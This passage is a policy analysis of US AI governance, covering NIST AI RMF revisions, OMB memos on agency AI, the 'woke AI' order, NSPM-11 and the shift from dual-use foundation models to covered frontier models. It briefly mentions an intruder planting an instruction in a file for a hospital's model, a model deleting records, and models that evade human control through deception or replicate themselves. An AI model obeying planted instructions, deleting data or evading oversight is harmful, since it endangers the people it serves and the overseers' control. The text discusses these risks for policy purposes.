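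Deleting the whole of GOVERN 3 would also remove subcategory GOVERN 3.2, under which organizations define people's roles in working with AI systems and overseeing them. The hospital in the earlier example would decide under GOVERN 3.2 whether a member of staff has to approve deletions. This task has nothing to do with workforce diversity, so NIST would presumably want to keep it under another heading, but renumbering it would break references in other documents. NIST's own generative AI profile has five suggested actions under GOVERN 3.2 and none under GOVERN 3.1, the subcategory on diverse teams.

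NIST argued for diverse teams on practical grounds, writing that people with different backgrounds share their assumptions about a technology more openly and so have more chances to notice problems. It cited no study for this in the framework. Most of these passages mention disciplines, expertise or experience as well as demographics, so NIST could delete the demographic part and keep the rest of the argument.

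The passages on bias matter more because they concern how AI systems behave. NIST described three kinds of bias and said that each can occur without prejudice or discriminatory intent. Computational and statistical bias often comes from samples that do not represent the people a system will serve. Human-cognitive bias comes from how people interpret a system's output or fill in missing information. Systemic bias can exist in datasets, organizations and society. The administration is more likely to see a social agenda in systemic bias than in computational and statistical bias, which is close to ordinary measurement error.

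Suppose the hospital buys a model that looks for skin cancer, and the model misses more cancers on dark skin because it was trained mostly on pictures of pale skin. NIST's fairness section covers this failure, but so do other parts of the framework. NIST said in the accuracy section that organizations may break down their results by segments of the data, and it warned in an appendix that data may not represent the setting where a system will be used. The hospital could therefore still find the error by following a framework without a fairness section, though it would have less reason to look because the breakdown is optional.

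The broadest reading of the instruction is also hard to reconcile with the law. In the 2020 act that led to the framework, Congress told NIST to define the aspects of trustworthy AI, including fairness and bias. NIST can change how it discusses these subjects, but it would struggle to justify dropping them under the act.

The environmental passages are brief. NIST did not mention carbon or emissions in AI RMF 1.0. It listed the energy and environmental effects of heavy computing among the risks that AI shares with other software, and in MEASURE 2.12 it asks organizations to assess and document them. The word "planet" appears mostly in lists of what AI can affect. Removing every environmental reference would also require changing the definition of "safe", under which a system should not endanger the environment. NIST took that definition, which covers chemical spills as well as climate change,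 from an international technical standard.

Even on the broad reading, the instruction would directly affect only about five of the framework's 72 subcategories. The subcategories on security, privacy, documentation and most kinds of testing would stay. The main loss would be fairness, one of the framework's seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

### The generative AI profile

Misinformation does appear in NIST AI 600-1, the 2024 profile that defines twelve risks of generative AI. It is unclear whether the instruction covers this document. The profile is a companion to the AI RMF and has the framework's name in its title, but the notice on NIST's website described the task as revising "the NIST AI RMF (1.0)", the 2023 document, which never mentions misinformation. If NIST means this literally, it will leave the profile unchanged.

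In the profile's entry on information integrity, NIST used "misinformation" for false or misleading content that someone produces or spreads unintentionally, and "disinformation" for content meant to deceive or harm. Its example was a synthetic image of an explosion at the Pentagon, which spread widely and caused a brief drop in the stock market. NIST took its description of trustworthy information from a 2022 White House research roadmap, which gives some support to the complaint that a government view of good information had entered technical guidance.

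Many of the suggested actions under this heading are less political and concern provenance, the record of where a piece of content came from and who has changed it. For example, NIST suggested that organizations measure how well watermarking works and put provenance requirements in contracts with suppliers. Such measures can expose a forged image whatever opinion it supports. NIST also suggested that organizations reconsider how much risk they will tolerate in light of threats to public information integrity, "including impacts on democratic processes". A company can hardly follow that advice without making political judgments. NIST could respond to the instruction by removing that suggestion and replacing "misinformation" with "false content", which would leave most of the practical advice in place.

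The entry on harmful bias contains a similar mixture. NIST wrote that image generators underrepresented women, racial minorities and people with disabilities when users asked for pictures of chief executives, doctors, lawyers and judges. A crude correction may produce an image like the one of George Washington that Vance complained about in Paris. NIST also warned that a language model may perform worse in languages other than English. That concern is harder to call ideological, because a model that performs poorly in Spanish is a worse product for Spanish speakers.

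Deleting passages by keyword could also remove text that has nothing to do with diversity policy. In the same entry, NIST used "content diversity" to mean variety in a model's outputs, and warned that training on too much synthetic data can reduce it, a fault known as model collapse.

In the entry on environmental impacts, NIST cited estimates that training one large language model can emit as much carbon as 300 round-trip flights between New York and San Francisco. It acknowledged that there was no agreed method for estimating the environmental effects of generative AI. The entry does not contain the phrase "climate change", so an edit that removed only that phrase would not change it.

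In June 2026 NIST still presented the profile on its main AI RMF page as a way to identify the risks of generative AI, although Trump had revoked Order 14110, which had required NIST to write it.

### The unfinished revision

NIST appears not to have published a revised framework by early December 2026, more than 16 months after the plan. In June, NIST wrote on its main AI RMF page that version 1.0 "is being revised". In July, NIST's *AI RMF Core*, the online copy of the framework's categories, had a notice that a new version was in progress, and in August the same notice was above the executive summary. NIST did not give a date for the new version in these notices.

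The framework has also kept its name. At the end of September the administration adopted "super intelligence" (SI) as its official term for all AI, and NIST retitled its AI web page to match. That page, *Super intelligence* (2017), last updated on 30 September 2026, still listed the "AI Risk Management Framework".

Two literal deletions should not take this long, so NIST may be planning a larger revision or may have put the work behind other tasks. Under rules NIST set for the framework in 2023, a major revision changes the first digit of the version number, a minor one changes the digit after the point, and a table records each change. If NIST follows these rules, the new version number will be an early clue to how it understood the instruction. Version 1.1 would suggest a light edit, and version 2.0 would suggest a rewrite.

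NIST also promised in 2023 to update the framework through a process open to all interested parties, and it planned a formal review by 2028. The instruction does not fit that process well, because the White House decided on the deletions before NIST had asked for comments. NIST could still consult on how to carry them out.

Until NIST finishes revising the framework, the 2023 text remains the official version, including GOVERN 3. A company writing an AI policy now can follow all of it, but has to guess which parts NIST will keep.

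### New guidance since the plan

While the revision was pending, NIST published a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a separate voluntary guide to computer security, to AI. Inside Privacy described its three areas as securing AI systems, using AI to improve cyber defenses, and defending against attackers who use AI. According to Crowell & Moring's *NIST Releases Draft Framework for AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment*, the profile adds priorities to the existing framework without replacing it. The public had until 30 January 2026 to comment. NIST's cybersecurity center held further working sessions in 2026 and has since changed the title to match the new federal vocabulary, as NCCoE's *Cyber SI Profile* shows.

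The third area goes beyond the AI RMF's definition of "secure", which mainly concerns attacks on AI systems. The profile could help the hospital defend itself against the intruder who hid an instruction in a file, and against one who used a model to write convincing emails to its staff. It would probably help little with the routine request that the hospital's own model misread.

In November 2026 NIST (2026) released another security document, a draft catalog of attacks on machine learning systems and ways to limit the damage. It focuses on AI agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

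Safety remained in NIST's guidance, however. In April 2026 NIST proposed a new AI RMF profile for critical infrastructure. *Concept Note* (Sheh and Stanley, 2026) begins with the demand for "enhanced safety, security, reliability, capacity, and efficiency" and argues that operators need trustworthy AI systems. Its title also includes "Trustworthy AI", a term NIST had removed from its consortium's list of fields. Biden had wanted to make parts of the AI RMF mandatory for infrastructure operators, whereas NIST describes the new profile as offering practices for them to consider.

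NIST also continued to work on accidents. On 14 May 2026 it held a workshop on AI incidents with more than 400 participants. The resulting report, which NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced in November, covers cyberattacks on AI systems as well as harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions. NIST cited the Action Plan, which had also ordered the deletions, as the reason for this new safety work.

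A fifth document, a draft of templates for publicly documenting AI systems, is mainly about transparency. NIST took comments on it until 16 September 2026 and plans to pass the final draft to a standards organization, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial “Zero Draft” for AI Documentation* (2026).

The two most detailed security projects concern attackers, but the infrastructure and incident projects also cover ordinary failures, so NIST seems to be shifting its emphasis toward security more than replacing safety. None of the five documents is mainly about bias, misinformation or the environment. The consortium's group on the limitations of generative AI does study bias and misinformation, but it does so to help intelligence analysts. NIST has given the three subjects little new attention in its guidance, though it has not yet deleted them from the framework.

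### How voluntary guidance gains legal force

The AI RMF is voluntary, and NIST cannot stop anyone from using the 2023 text. The framework's wording still matters because state legislators and companies have referred to it in legally binding documents.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act of 2025 allows a company that discovers its own violation through an internal review to avoid liability if it substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or another recognized framework. Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems, in its original form, contained a similar defense for a company that found and corrected a violation and otherwise complied with the latest version of the AI Risk Management Framework or an equivalent.

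Because the laws refer to the latest version of NIST's guidance, NIST can change the conditions of the defense by editing it, without a vote in the state legislature. Under Colorado's original law, a broad revision could have let a company accused of discrimination defend itself by following federal guidance that no longer mentioned discrimination. This effect is limited because both states accept other frameworks, and in Colorado the company would still have had to correct the violation.

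The Action Plan also pressured states over their AI laws by telling agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI funding. The law firm Goodwin (2025), which calls the AI RMF a foundational document for AI governance, wondered how federal officials would judge the Texas law under this instruction.

Companies can also make parts of the framework binding by contract. A bank might require the supplier of a lending model to show how it meets MEASURE 2.11, the subcategory on fairness and bias. If NIST removes that subcategory, the bank can keep the requirement, but the supplier can reply that current federal guidance no longer includes it.

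Lawsuits are another possible route. Crowell & Moring warned that the Cyber AI Profile could become a de facto benchmark for regulators and plaintiffs judging whether a company took enough care with cybersecurity. The AI RMF could serve the same purpose for other risks. If a hospital's model missed a patient's cancer, the patient could argue that the hospital should have known about uneven accuracy because official guidance described it. That argument would be harder if NIST had withdrawn the description, though the patient could still cite medical research.

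### The case for and against the deletions

Critics of the instruction argue that NIST will stop naming harms that still occur. A model can still favor one group of job applicants after NIST stops calling this a fairness problem, but an employee seeking money to test for it can no longer cite federal guidance. Researchers also lose a common category for comparing results.

The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article "America's AI action plan aims to gut regulation and expand manufacturing" (2025) observed that the United States has little AI red tape to remove compared with the European Union. The AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so deleting passages from it would do even less to relieve companies of legal duties.

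The instruction's defenders have their strongest case on misinformation. Officials make mistakes and have political interests, so a government can use its definition of misinformation against its opponents. The guidance is voluntary, but contracts, state laws and lawsuits can pressure companies to follow it. A cautious company might then block claims that are disputed or that later turn out to be true. This argument applies better to the advice on democratic processes than to the advice on provenance, which does not require anyone to decide which opinions are correct.

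On diversity, defenders of the instruction can say that a measurement agency should assess AI systems and leave hiring to employers. That is a reasonable argument for removing GOVERN 3, but not for removing tests for bias, which measure what a system does. They can also defend removing climate by pointing out that NIST itself found no agreed way to estimate generative AI's environmental effects. Critics can answer that developing such methods is a measurement agency's job.

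The two sides also disagree about what free speech requires. Critics see a contradiction in defending free expression by telling government scientists which subjects to leave out. Defenders can reply that NIST's guidance is the government's own speech, which an elected administration may change, and that private researchers remain free to write about all three subjects. The reply is sound for private speech. But companies use the AI RMF partly because NIST developed it with hundreds of outside organizations, and it will be less useful to them if each new president deletes the previous one's subjects. Companies that want stable guidance would then have reason to rely on an international standard instead.

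## From "rights-impacting" to "high-impact": the rules for agencies' own AI

NIST's framework is voluntary, but federal agencies must follow the rules that the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets for their own use of AI. For 2025, 56 agencies reported 3,611 uses, about twice as many as the year before, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026).

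The Biden administration set its rules in March 2024 in OMB memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The Trump administration replaced them in April 2025 with OMB memo M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the federal chief information officer's office said that agencies were falling behind in adopting AI, largely because of "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes".

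*The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (2025), a law review article, calls the two memos "intermediate instruments", meaning tools that turn broad principles into procedures. Changing the wording of such a memo can directly change what an official has to do.

### Two categories become one

In 2024 OMB sorted riskier uses of AI into two categories. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output served as "a principal basis" for a decision or action about a particular person or organization. The decision or action also had to have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on their civil rights, liberties or privacy, their equal opportunities, or their access to critical government services. AI was "safety-impacting" if its output led directly to an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect the safety of human life, the climate or environment,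 critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. Some uses, such as medical diagnosis, fell into both categories.

In 2025 OMB put a single category in their place. "High-impact" AI is AI whose output serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on any of these:

- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy;
- access to education, housing, insurance, credit, employment and other programs;
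- access to critical government resources or services;
- human health and safety;
- critical infrastructure or public safety;
- strategic assets, including classified information.

OMB's new definition covers most of the same things, but it no longer includes the climate and environment, the explicit mention of voting infrastructure and elections, or the phrase "equal opportunities".

Each memo also lists uses that OMB presumes belong in the category. FedScoop noted that the newer list no longer includes election integrity or copying a person's voice or likeness without consent. OMB also removed detecting emotions, monitoring students and recommending who should have custody of a child. Agencies should still treat these uses as high-impact if they meet the definition, but OMB no longer presumes that they do.

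A less visible change to the presumption may matter more. The 2024 memo applied it when AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome of a listed activity. The 2025 memo applies it when AI serves as a principal basis for the decision, which is already the main condition in the definition. Neither memo defines "principal basis", so agencies have had to interpret it.

### Safeguards, waivers and exemptions

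| Safeguard | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before use | Both categories | Kept |
| Impact assessment | Both categories; agencies should not use AI unless its benefits meaningfully outweigh its risks | Kept, with a cost analysis and the signature of the official who accepts the risk, but without the rule on benefits |
| Review by someone outside the development team | Both categories | Kept, within the impact assessment |
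| Monitoring, staff training and human oversight | Both categories | Kept |
| Human review and appeal | Rights-impacting AI | Kept, for all high-impact AI |
| Public consultation | Affected communities, for rights-impacting AI | A way for users and the public to send feedback, for all high-impact AI |
| Tests for unequal performance across demographic groups | Rights-impacting AI | Gone |
| Notice to people harmed by an AI-supported decision | Rights-impacting AI | Gone |
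| Choice of a human alternative | Rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Gone, except in some pilots |

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply with the first set of safeguards and until 3 April 2026 to comply with the second. Under both memos, an agency must stop using AI that does not comply, unless it has a waiver.

The waiver rules hardly changed. An agency's chief AI officer may waive a safeguard after finding in writing that it would increase overall risks to safety or rights or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer cannot delegate the decision and must report it to OMB within 30 days, and the agency must publish a summary.

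But agencies gained other ways to avoid the safeguards. OMB now exempts pilot programs of limited scale and duration if the chief AI officer certifies them. That could be a large exemption, since FedScoop reported that most uses in the 2025 inventory were still in pilots or earlier stages. Agencies can also decide more easily that a listed use is not high-impact. In 2024 only the chief AI officer could decide this, based on a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days. Now another official can decide and notify the chief AI officer in writing, and OMB receives the explanation if it asks.

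### A benefits claim under both memos

Suppose an agency uses a model trained on past decisions to read disability benefit claims and recommend approval or refusal, and an official makes the final decision. The model isn't given anyone's ethnicity, but it recommends refusing too many valid claims from one ethnic group because it counts the ZIP codes where members of that group tend to live against a claim.

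Both of OMB's lists include decisions about benefits. Under the 2024 rules, the agency had to check whether the model could use other information as a proxy for a protected characteristic, and whether its accuracy differed significantly between demographic groups. Either check could have exposed the problem with the postcodes. The agency then had to reduce disparities that led to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If it could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the model for decisions. It also had to tell refused claimants that AI had contributed to the decision, give them access to human review, and let people choose a human process from the start where practicable.

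Under the 2025 rules, the agency must still test the model, assess its effects on civil rights, describe any data on protected classes, and plan how to reduce expected harms "such as unlawful discrimination". It must later monitor the model for possible violations of civil rights law. But OMB does not tell the agency to compare results between groups or to look for proxies. A claimant who is refused can appeal when the agency considers this appropriate, but may never learn that a model was used.

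OMB also changed its description of the risk. The 2024 version listed outputs that "are discriminatory or have a discriminatory effect" among the factors that create risk. The 2025 version refers to outputs that "discriminate on the basis of a protected characteristic". The model in the example clearly has a discriminatory effect, but an official could argue that it discriminates on the basis of postcodes rather than a protected characteristic.

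Supporters of the shorter list can point out that civil rights law still binds every agency, and that the old duty to reduce disparities that "decrease equity" required a political judgment. This is a fair objection to the word "equity", but it does not explain why OMB dropped the comparison between groups, which an agency would also need to find unlawful discrimination.

### When an official has the last word

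The agency might also conclude that its benefits model is not high-impact, because an official decides each claim. In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which oversees federal employment, used similar reasoning to advise agencies that AI for evaluating job applicants is generally not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OPM argued that the AI's output generally does not serve as a principal basis for the decision when an official independently reviews the data and the reasoning before adopting the AI's work.

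OMB had written that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight. OPM tried to reconcile the two positions by saying oversight alone does not exempt a use, but an independent review gives the decision its own justification. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told FedScoop that a tool that summarizes and recommends candidates will probably strongly influence who gets the job. He said other agencies had used the same logic in their inventories.

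OPM's distinction is sound if officials review each case independently. But people tend to accept a computer's suggestions too readily. OMB called this "automation bias" in 2024 and told agencies to counter it through training. An agency that relies on human review to decide that a use is not high-impact can then skip safeguards, including the training and oversight that would help make that review careful.

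FedScoop found that agencies already differ widely in how many of their AI uses they call high-impact. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning* also criticizes agencies for applying the label inconsistently.

### Ideological bias

In the 2024 memo, bias mainly meant that a system treated some groups of people worse than others. In July 2025, Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), which gave bias the added meaning of political slant in a model's answers for federal purchasing. The same day, the White House told NIST to delete diversity language from its risk framework.

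Trump called "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) one of the most "pervasive and destructive" ideologies and a threat to reliable AI. His examples were an image model that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and the Founding Fathers, and a chatbot's answer that a user should not "misgender" someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. His definition of DEI includes both discrimination by race or sex and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism.

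The order tells agencies to buy only large language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". "Truth-seeking" means that a model should answer factual questions truthfully, prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means that it should be a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. If a vendor breaks these terms and does not fix the problem, the agency can cancel the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

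In December 2025 OMB issued M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), which explains how to apply the principles. The guidance restates the second principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must put the principles into new contracts and, where practicable, into existing ones. They must request at least four things from a vendor: its acceptable use policy, a summary document about the model or its data, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may also ask for the vendor's instructions to the model, its content filters, and its bias test methods and results. The guidance expires after two years unless OMB extends it.

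If the agency's benefits model is a language model, its contract must now address political slant. None of these documents requires the agency to check whether the model makes more mistakes about one group of claimants than others.

### Can anyone measure neutrality neutrally?

OMB mentions that one way to test for slant is to give a model pairs of prompts on political topics. A tester might ask for a speech praising a Republican senator and another praising a Democratic one, then compare their length and warmth. But the tester has to choose the topics, decide which prompts are equivalent, and set how much difference is acceptable, and people with different politics will make those choices differently.

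Equal treatment is also the wrong standard when the evidence favors one side. A model that gives both sides of a settled factual question equal weight may pass a neutrality test but fail at truth-seeking. The order makes this harder by calling unconscious bias an ideological concept. Researchers study it empirically, so an accurate summary of their findings could look like a violation.

The administration relies mainly on disclosure. Under the order published in the Federal Register, OMB must account for technical limits, avoid "over-prescription" and let vendors meet the neutrality principle by disclosing their ideological judgments, for example by publishing a model's instructions. An agency can then see a model's slant without measuring it. Trump also limited the order to government purchases, saying that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market but should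 not buy ones that sacrifice accuracy to ideology.

Disclosure is a reasonable way to deal with slant that a developer adds on purpose, since the instructions may show it, but it is less useful for slant that a model picks up from its training data. Someone still has to decide whether a vendor has broken the contract. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticized OMB for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. Others worried that officials would have too much discretion.

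That worry grew when the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's main purchasing agency, drafted a standard contract clause. According to MeriTalk, the draft would have let the government run its own automated tests for bias and ideological content and suspend any system that failed. GSA softened the clause in the final version, which became mandatory for new contracts on 19 October 2026. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) reports that GSA removed the list of principles and most uses of the term "unbiased AI principles", and instead asked vendors for "reasonable efforts" toward accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, said the changes showed how unworkable the requirement was.

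GSA kept the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will she did not know what the phrase meant and that officials could use it to reject a vendor over content they disliked. Anex-Ries thought the shorter clause left less room for political abuse than the draft.

### National security agencies

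Neither of OMB's two memos on agency use covers AI in national security systems. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a separate memorandum, NSPM-11, for the military, the intelligence agencies and related offices (White House, *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise*, 2026). It replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum 25. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, the administration said Biden's memorandum had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described the new memorandum as a shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption.

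Trump barred these agencies from developing or using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias, or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance". The surveillance limit adds little, because it forbids only what officials already lack the authority to do. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, accused the administration of supporting constitutional rights in words only in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). Trump set no new limit on autonomous weapons in the memorandum but gave the Secretary of War 90 days to update the existing directive.

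The restrictions on suppliers are more concrete. Agencies must ensure that no company can disable an AI system that the military depends on, or materially change it without the government's approval. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year. Commanders and agency heads "remain responsible and accountable" for their own conduct, but the White House text does not create an independent body to check it.

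Trump also ordered a policy on governing AI in national security systems. The policy should match civilian rules such as M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate", so some of the safeguards for high-impact AI could apply to systems that OMB had left out, depending on how officials interpret that phrase.

The word "safety" does not appear in NSPM-11. The White House wants AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and it defines AI security as protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of AI systems. This definition covers an attack on a model but not a terrorist's use of a working one. The memorandum's other terms cover much of what officials used to call safety. Robustness means performing well even outside the intended conditions, so a targeting system that mistakes a civilian truck for a military one in fog is not robust, even if no enemy has interfered with it.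 Controllability means being able to monitor a system and correct it. The definition of "AI incident response" includes recovering from "intentional or unintentional" data loss, so it would apply if a military hospital's model deleted patient records, whether an intruder had tricked the model or it had misread a routine request. However, none of the memorandum's instructions uses that term, so the definition alone does not require anyone to respond.

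## The "dual-use foundation model" category after the revocation of Executive Order 14110

OMB's memos govern the AI that agencies use themselves. The government also needs a way to decide which private companies' models are dangerous enough to deserve its attention. Biden used the reporting category "dual-use foundation model" for this, but it lapsed when Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. Trump did not replace it until June 2026, when he introduced the "covered frontier model".

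### What counted as a dual-use foundation model

Section 3(k) of Biden's order, as printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), sets five conditions, and a model had to meet all of them:

- It learned from broad data, such as a large part of the public internet.
- It generally used self-supervision, which means learning by predicting parts of the data without people labeling the right answers.
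- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.
- People could apply it in a wide range of contexts.
- It performed very well, or someone could easily modify it to perform very well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety.

Biden gave three examples of the last condition. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting weaknesses in a wide range of targets. Or it might evade human control or oversight through deception or obfuscation. Federal policy later treated this third danger quite differently from the other two. The words "such as" before the examples left room for others, so a model that could help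 someone crash a financial market might have qualified as a risk to economic security.

The weapons and cyber examples involve an adversary, but a model that evades control can do harm without one. Biden therefore put a pure safety risk in the same legal category as two risks that the Trump administration later called national security risks.

Under Biden's order, a model also met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards against dangerous uses. A chatbot that refused to discuss nerve agents would still count if it was capable of explaining how to make them, because a determined user might get around the refusal. In June 2026 officials acted against two Anthropic models over a reported way to get around their safeguards.

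The minimum parameter count made the category narrower. NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications agency, noted that AI researchers used the term "foundation model" without such a minimum, and that not all foundation models have dual-use abilities. A small model that was unusually capable in chemistry would have fallen outside Biden's definition, no matter how dangerous it was.

### The reporting thresholds

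A company cannot know before training whether a model will be good at designing weapons, so companies could not use the definition alone to decide when to report. Biden told the Commerce Department to set technical conditions for reporting and to update them regularly. Until the department set them, companies had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (single calculations, such as one multiplication). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³ operations, a thousand times lower.

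Engineers estimate the operations needed to train a language model with a simple rule:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The 6 is about how many operations the computer does per parameter for each token during training. It does about two to make a prediction (a multiplication and an addition) and about four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

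Take a model with 400 billion parameters that learns from 15 trillion tokens, which is roughly the scale of the largest model Meta released in 2024:

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations

This is a little over a third of the threshold. The model has far more than "tens of billions" of parameters and might meet the rest of the definition too, but the interim rule would not have required its developer to report it. A model of the same size would have had to be trained on about 42 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations.

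The thresholds determined who had to file a report, so a model could also require one without meeting the definition, which described the models that worried the government. For example, training a biology model with 5 billion parameters on 4 trillion tokens of genetic data takes about 1.2 × 10²³ operations. That was enough to require a report, although the model was too small to be a dual-use foundation model.

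Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report. The main condition was a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that rate, a cluster would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about 12 days. Real clusters run well below their theoretical maximum, so a training run of that size would take longer.

Until NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming, the companies' reports had to include the results of any tests they had run on whether a model could help with biological weapons, discover and exploit software flaws, use software to influence real or virtual events, or replicate itself. The order did not require the companies to run these tests.

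### What the revocation ended and what it left

The reporting duty ended when the order was revoked. The duty was based on the Defense Production Act, which is still law, so a later president could impose a similar one.

The Commerce Department had begun to turn the duty into a permanent regulation. In September 2024 its export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposal to add AI to its existing rules on industrial surveys. According to AGORA, companies would have had to notify the bureau every quarter about training runs and clusters above set thresholds, or confirm that they had nothing to report. The bureau appears to have in effect abandoned the proposal, which is not binding, without finishing or formally withdrawing it.

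The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guidance *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025) gives developers voluntary advice on finding, measuring and reducing the risk that people will use their models to harm public safety or national security. The institute released this second draft on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office. NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* explains that the institute revised the first draft after comments from more than 70 experts. The new version has three appendices, which cover ways to measure misuse risk, chemical and biological misuse, and cyber misuse. It also advises developers to assess "marginal risk", which is close to the "uplift" that testers measure.

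Much of the draft fits the security agenda of 2025, since it deals with people who use models to cause harm. NIST updated its announcement on 4 February 2025, two weeks after the revocation, and still invited comments until 15 March. In March 2026 NIST still listed the document as a draft, and it appears not to have published a final version since. Developers can still follow the draft, though its title refers to a legal category that no longer exists. The renamed center has meanwhile added AI 800-3, on the statistics of testing language models, and AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release, to the same series.

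### The threshold in state law

Two state laws use the 10²⁶ threshold from Biden's order. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Unlike Biden's order, it explicitly counts operations used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and the developer rewards good results. Developers must publish a report before they release a new frontier model, and the largest must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, uses the same threshold.

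California also kept the examples of danger from Biden's order. Its definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. After the federal government dropped its reporting threshold, California made that threshold a condition for public disclosure.

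### The covered frontier model

The new federal category grew out of concern about hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so capable at cyber operations that the company gave it only to selected partners, through Project Glasswing. Officials then began drafting an executive order. An early version asked companies to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before publication, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*. The administration dropped that version after companies complained of overregulation.

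Trump signed the final order on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave agencies 60 days to set up a process with four steps:

1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building crosses the threshold. The NSA director decides, after consulting other officials, and a model that crosses it becomes a "covered frontier model".
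3. The developer can give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who use the model early to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

The third step provides 30 days of access before the trusted partners receive the model, although commentators often describe it as 30 days before public release. The public may have to wait longer, and Trump did not say how long.

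The order does not contain the word "safety". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) interpreted it as continuing a shift from AI safety to AI security. The report also observed that Trump had not defined "covered frontier model" in the order. He only said how the agencies should arrive at a definition, which would depend on a secret test.

NIST has a smaller role than it had in 2023. Its director is one of several officials the leading agencies must consult, and Trump did not mention the center that already tests models for companies. *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI* collects reactions from ten specialists at the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy research organization. One of them, Tess deBlanc-Knowles, called the order promising but warned that it created a second track for testing beside the center's,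 and that companies might not know which agency to work with.

In section 3(c), Trump wrote that nothing in the section should be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new AI models. This prevents officials from citing the section as authority to license models, but it leaves their powers under other laws intact, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later. Some reports, including Defense One's, overstated the clause by saying that Trump had forbidden such requirements.

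### The two categories compared

| | Dual-use foundation model, 2023 | Covered frontier model, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers covered | Weapons, cyberattacks, evasion of human control, and other serious risks to security, the economy, public health or safety | Advanced cyber abilities |
| Trigger | Size and dangerous abilities for the definition; training operations for the duty to report | A threshold on a benchmark |
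| Who decides | The developer, by counting its own operations against a federal threshold | The NSA director |
| Publicity | Definition and thresholds published | Benchmark and threshold classified |
| Legal force | Mandatory reports, with no power to delay a release | Voluntary testing and early access |

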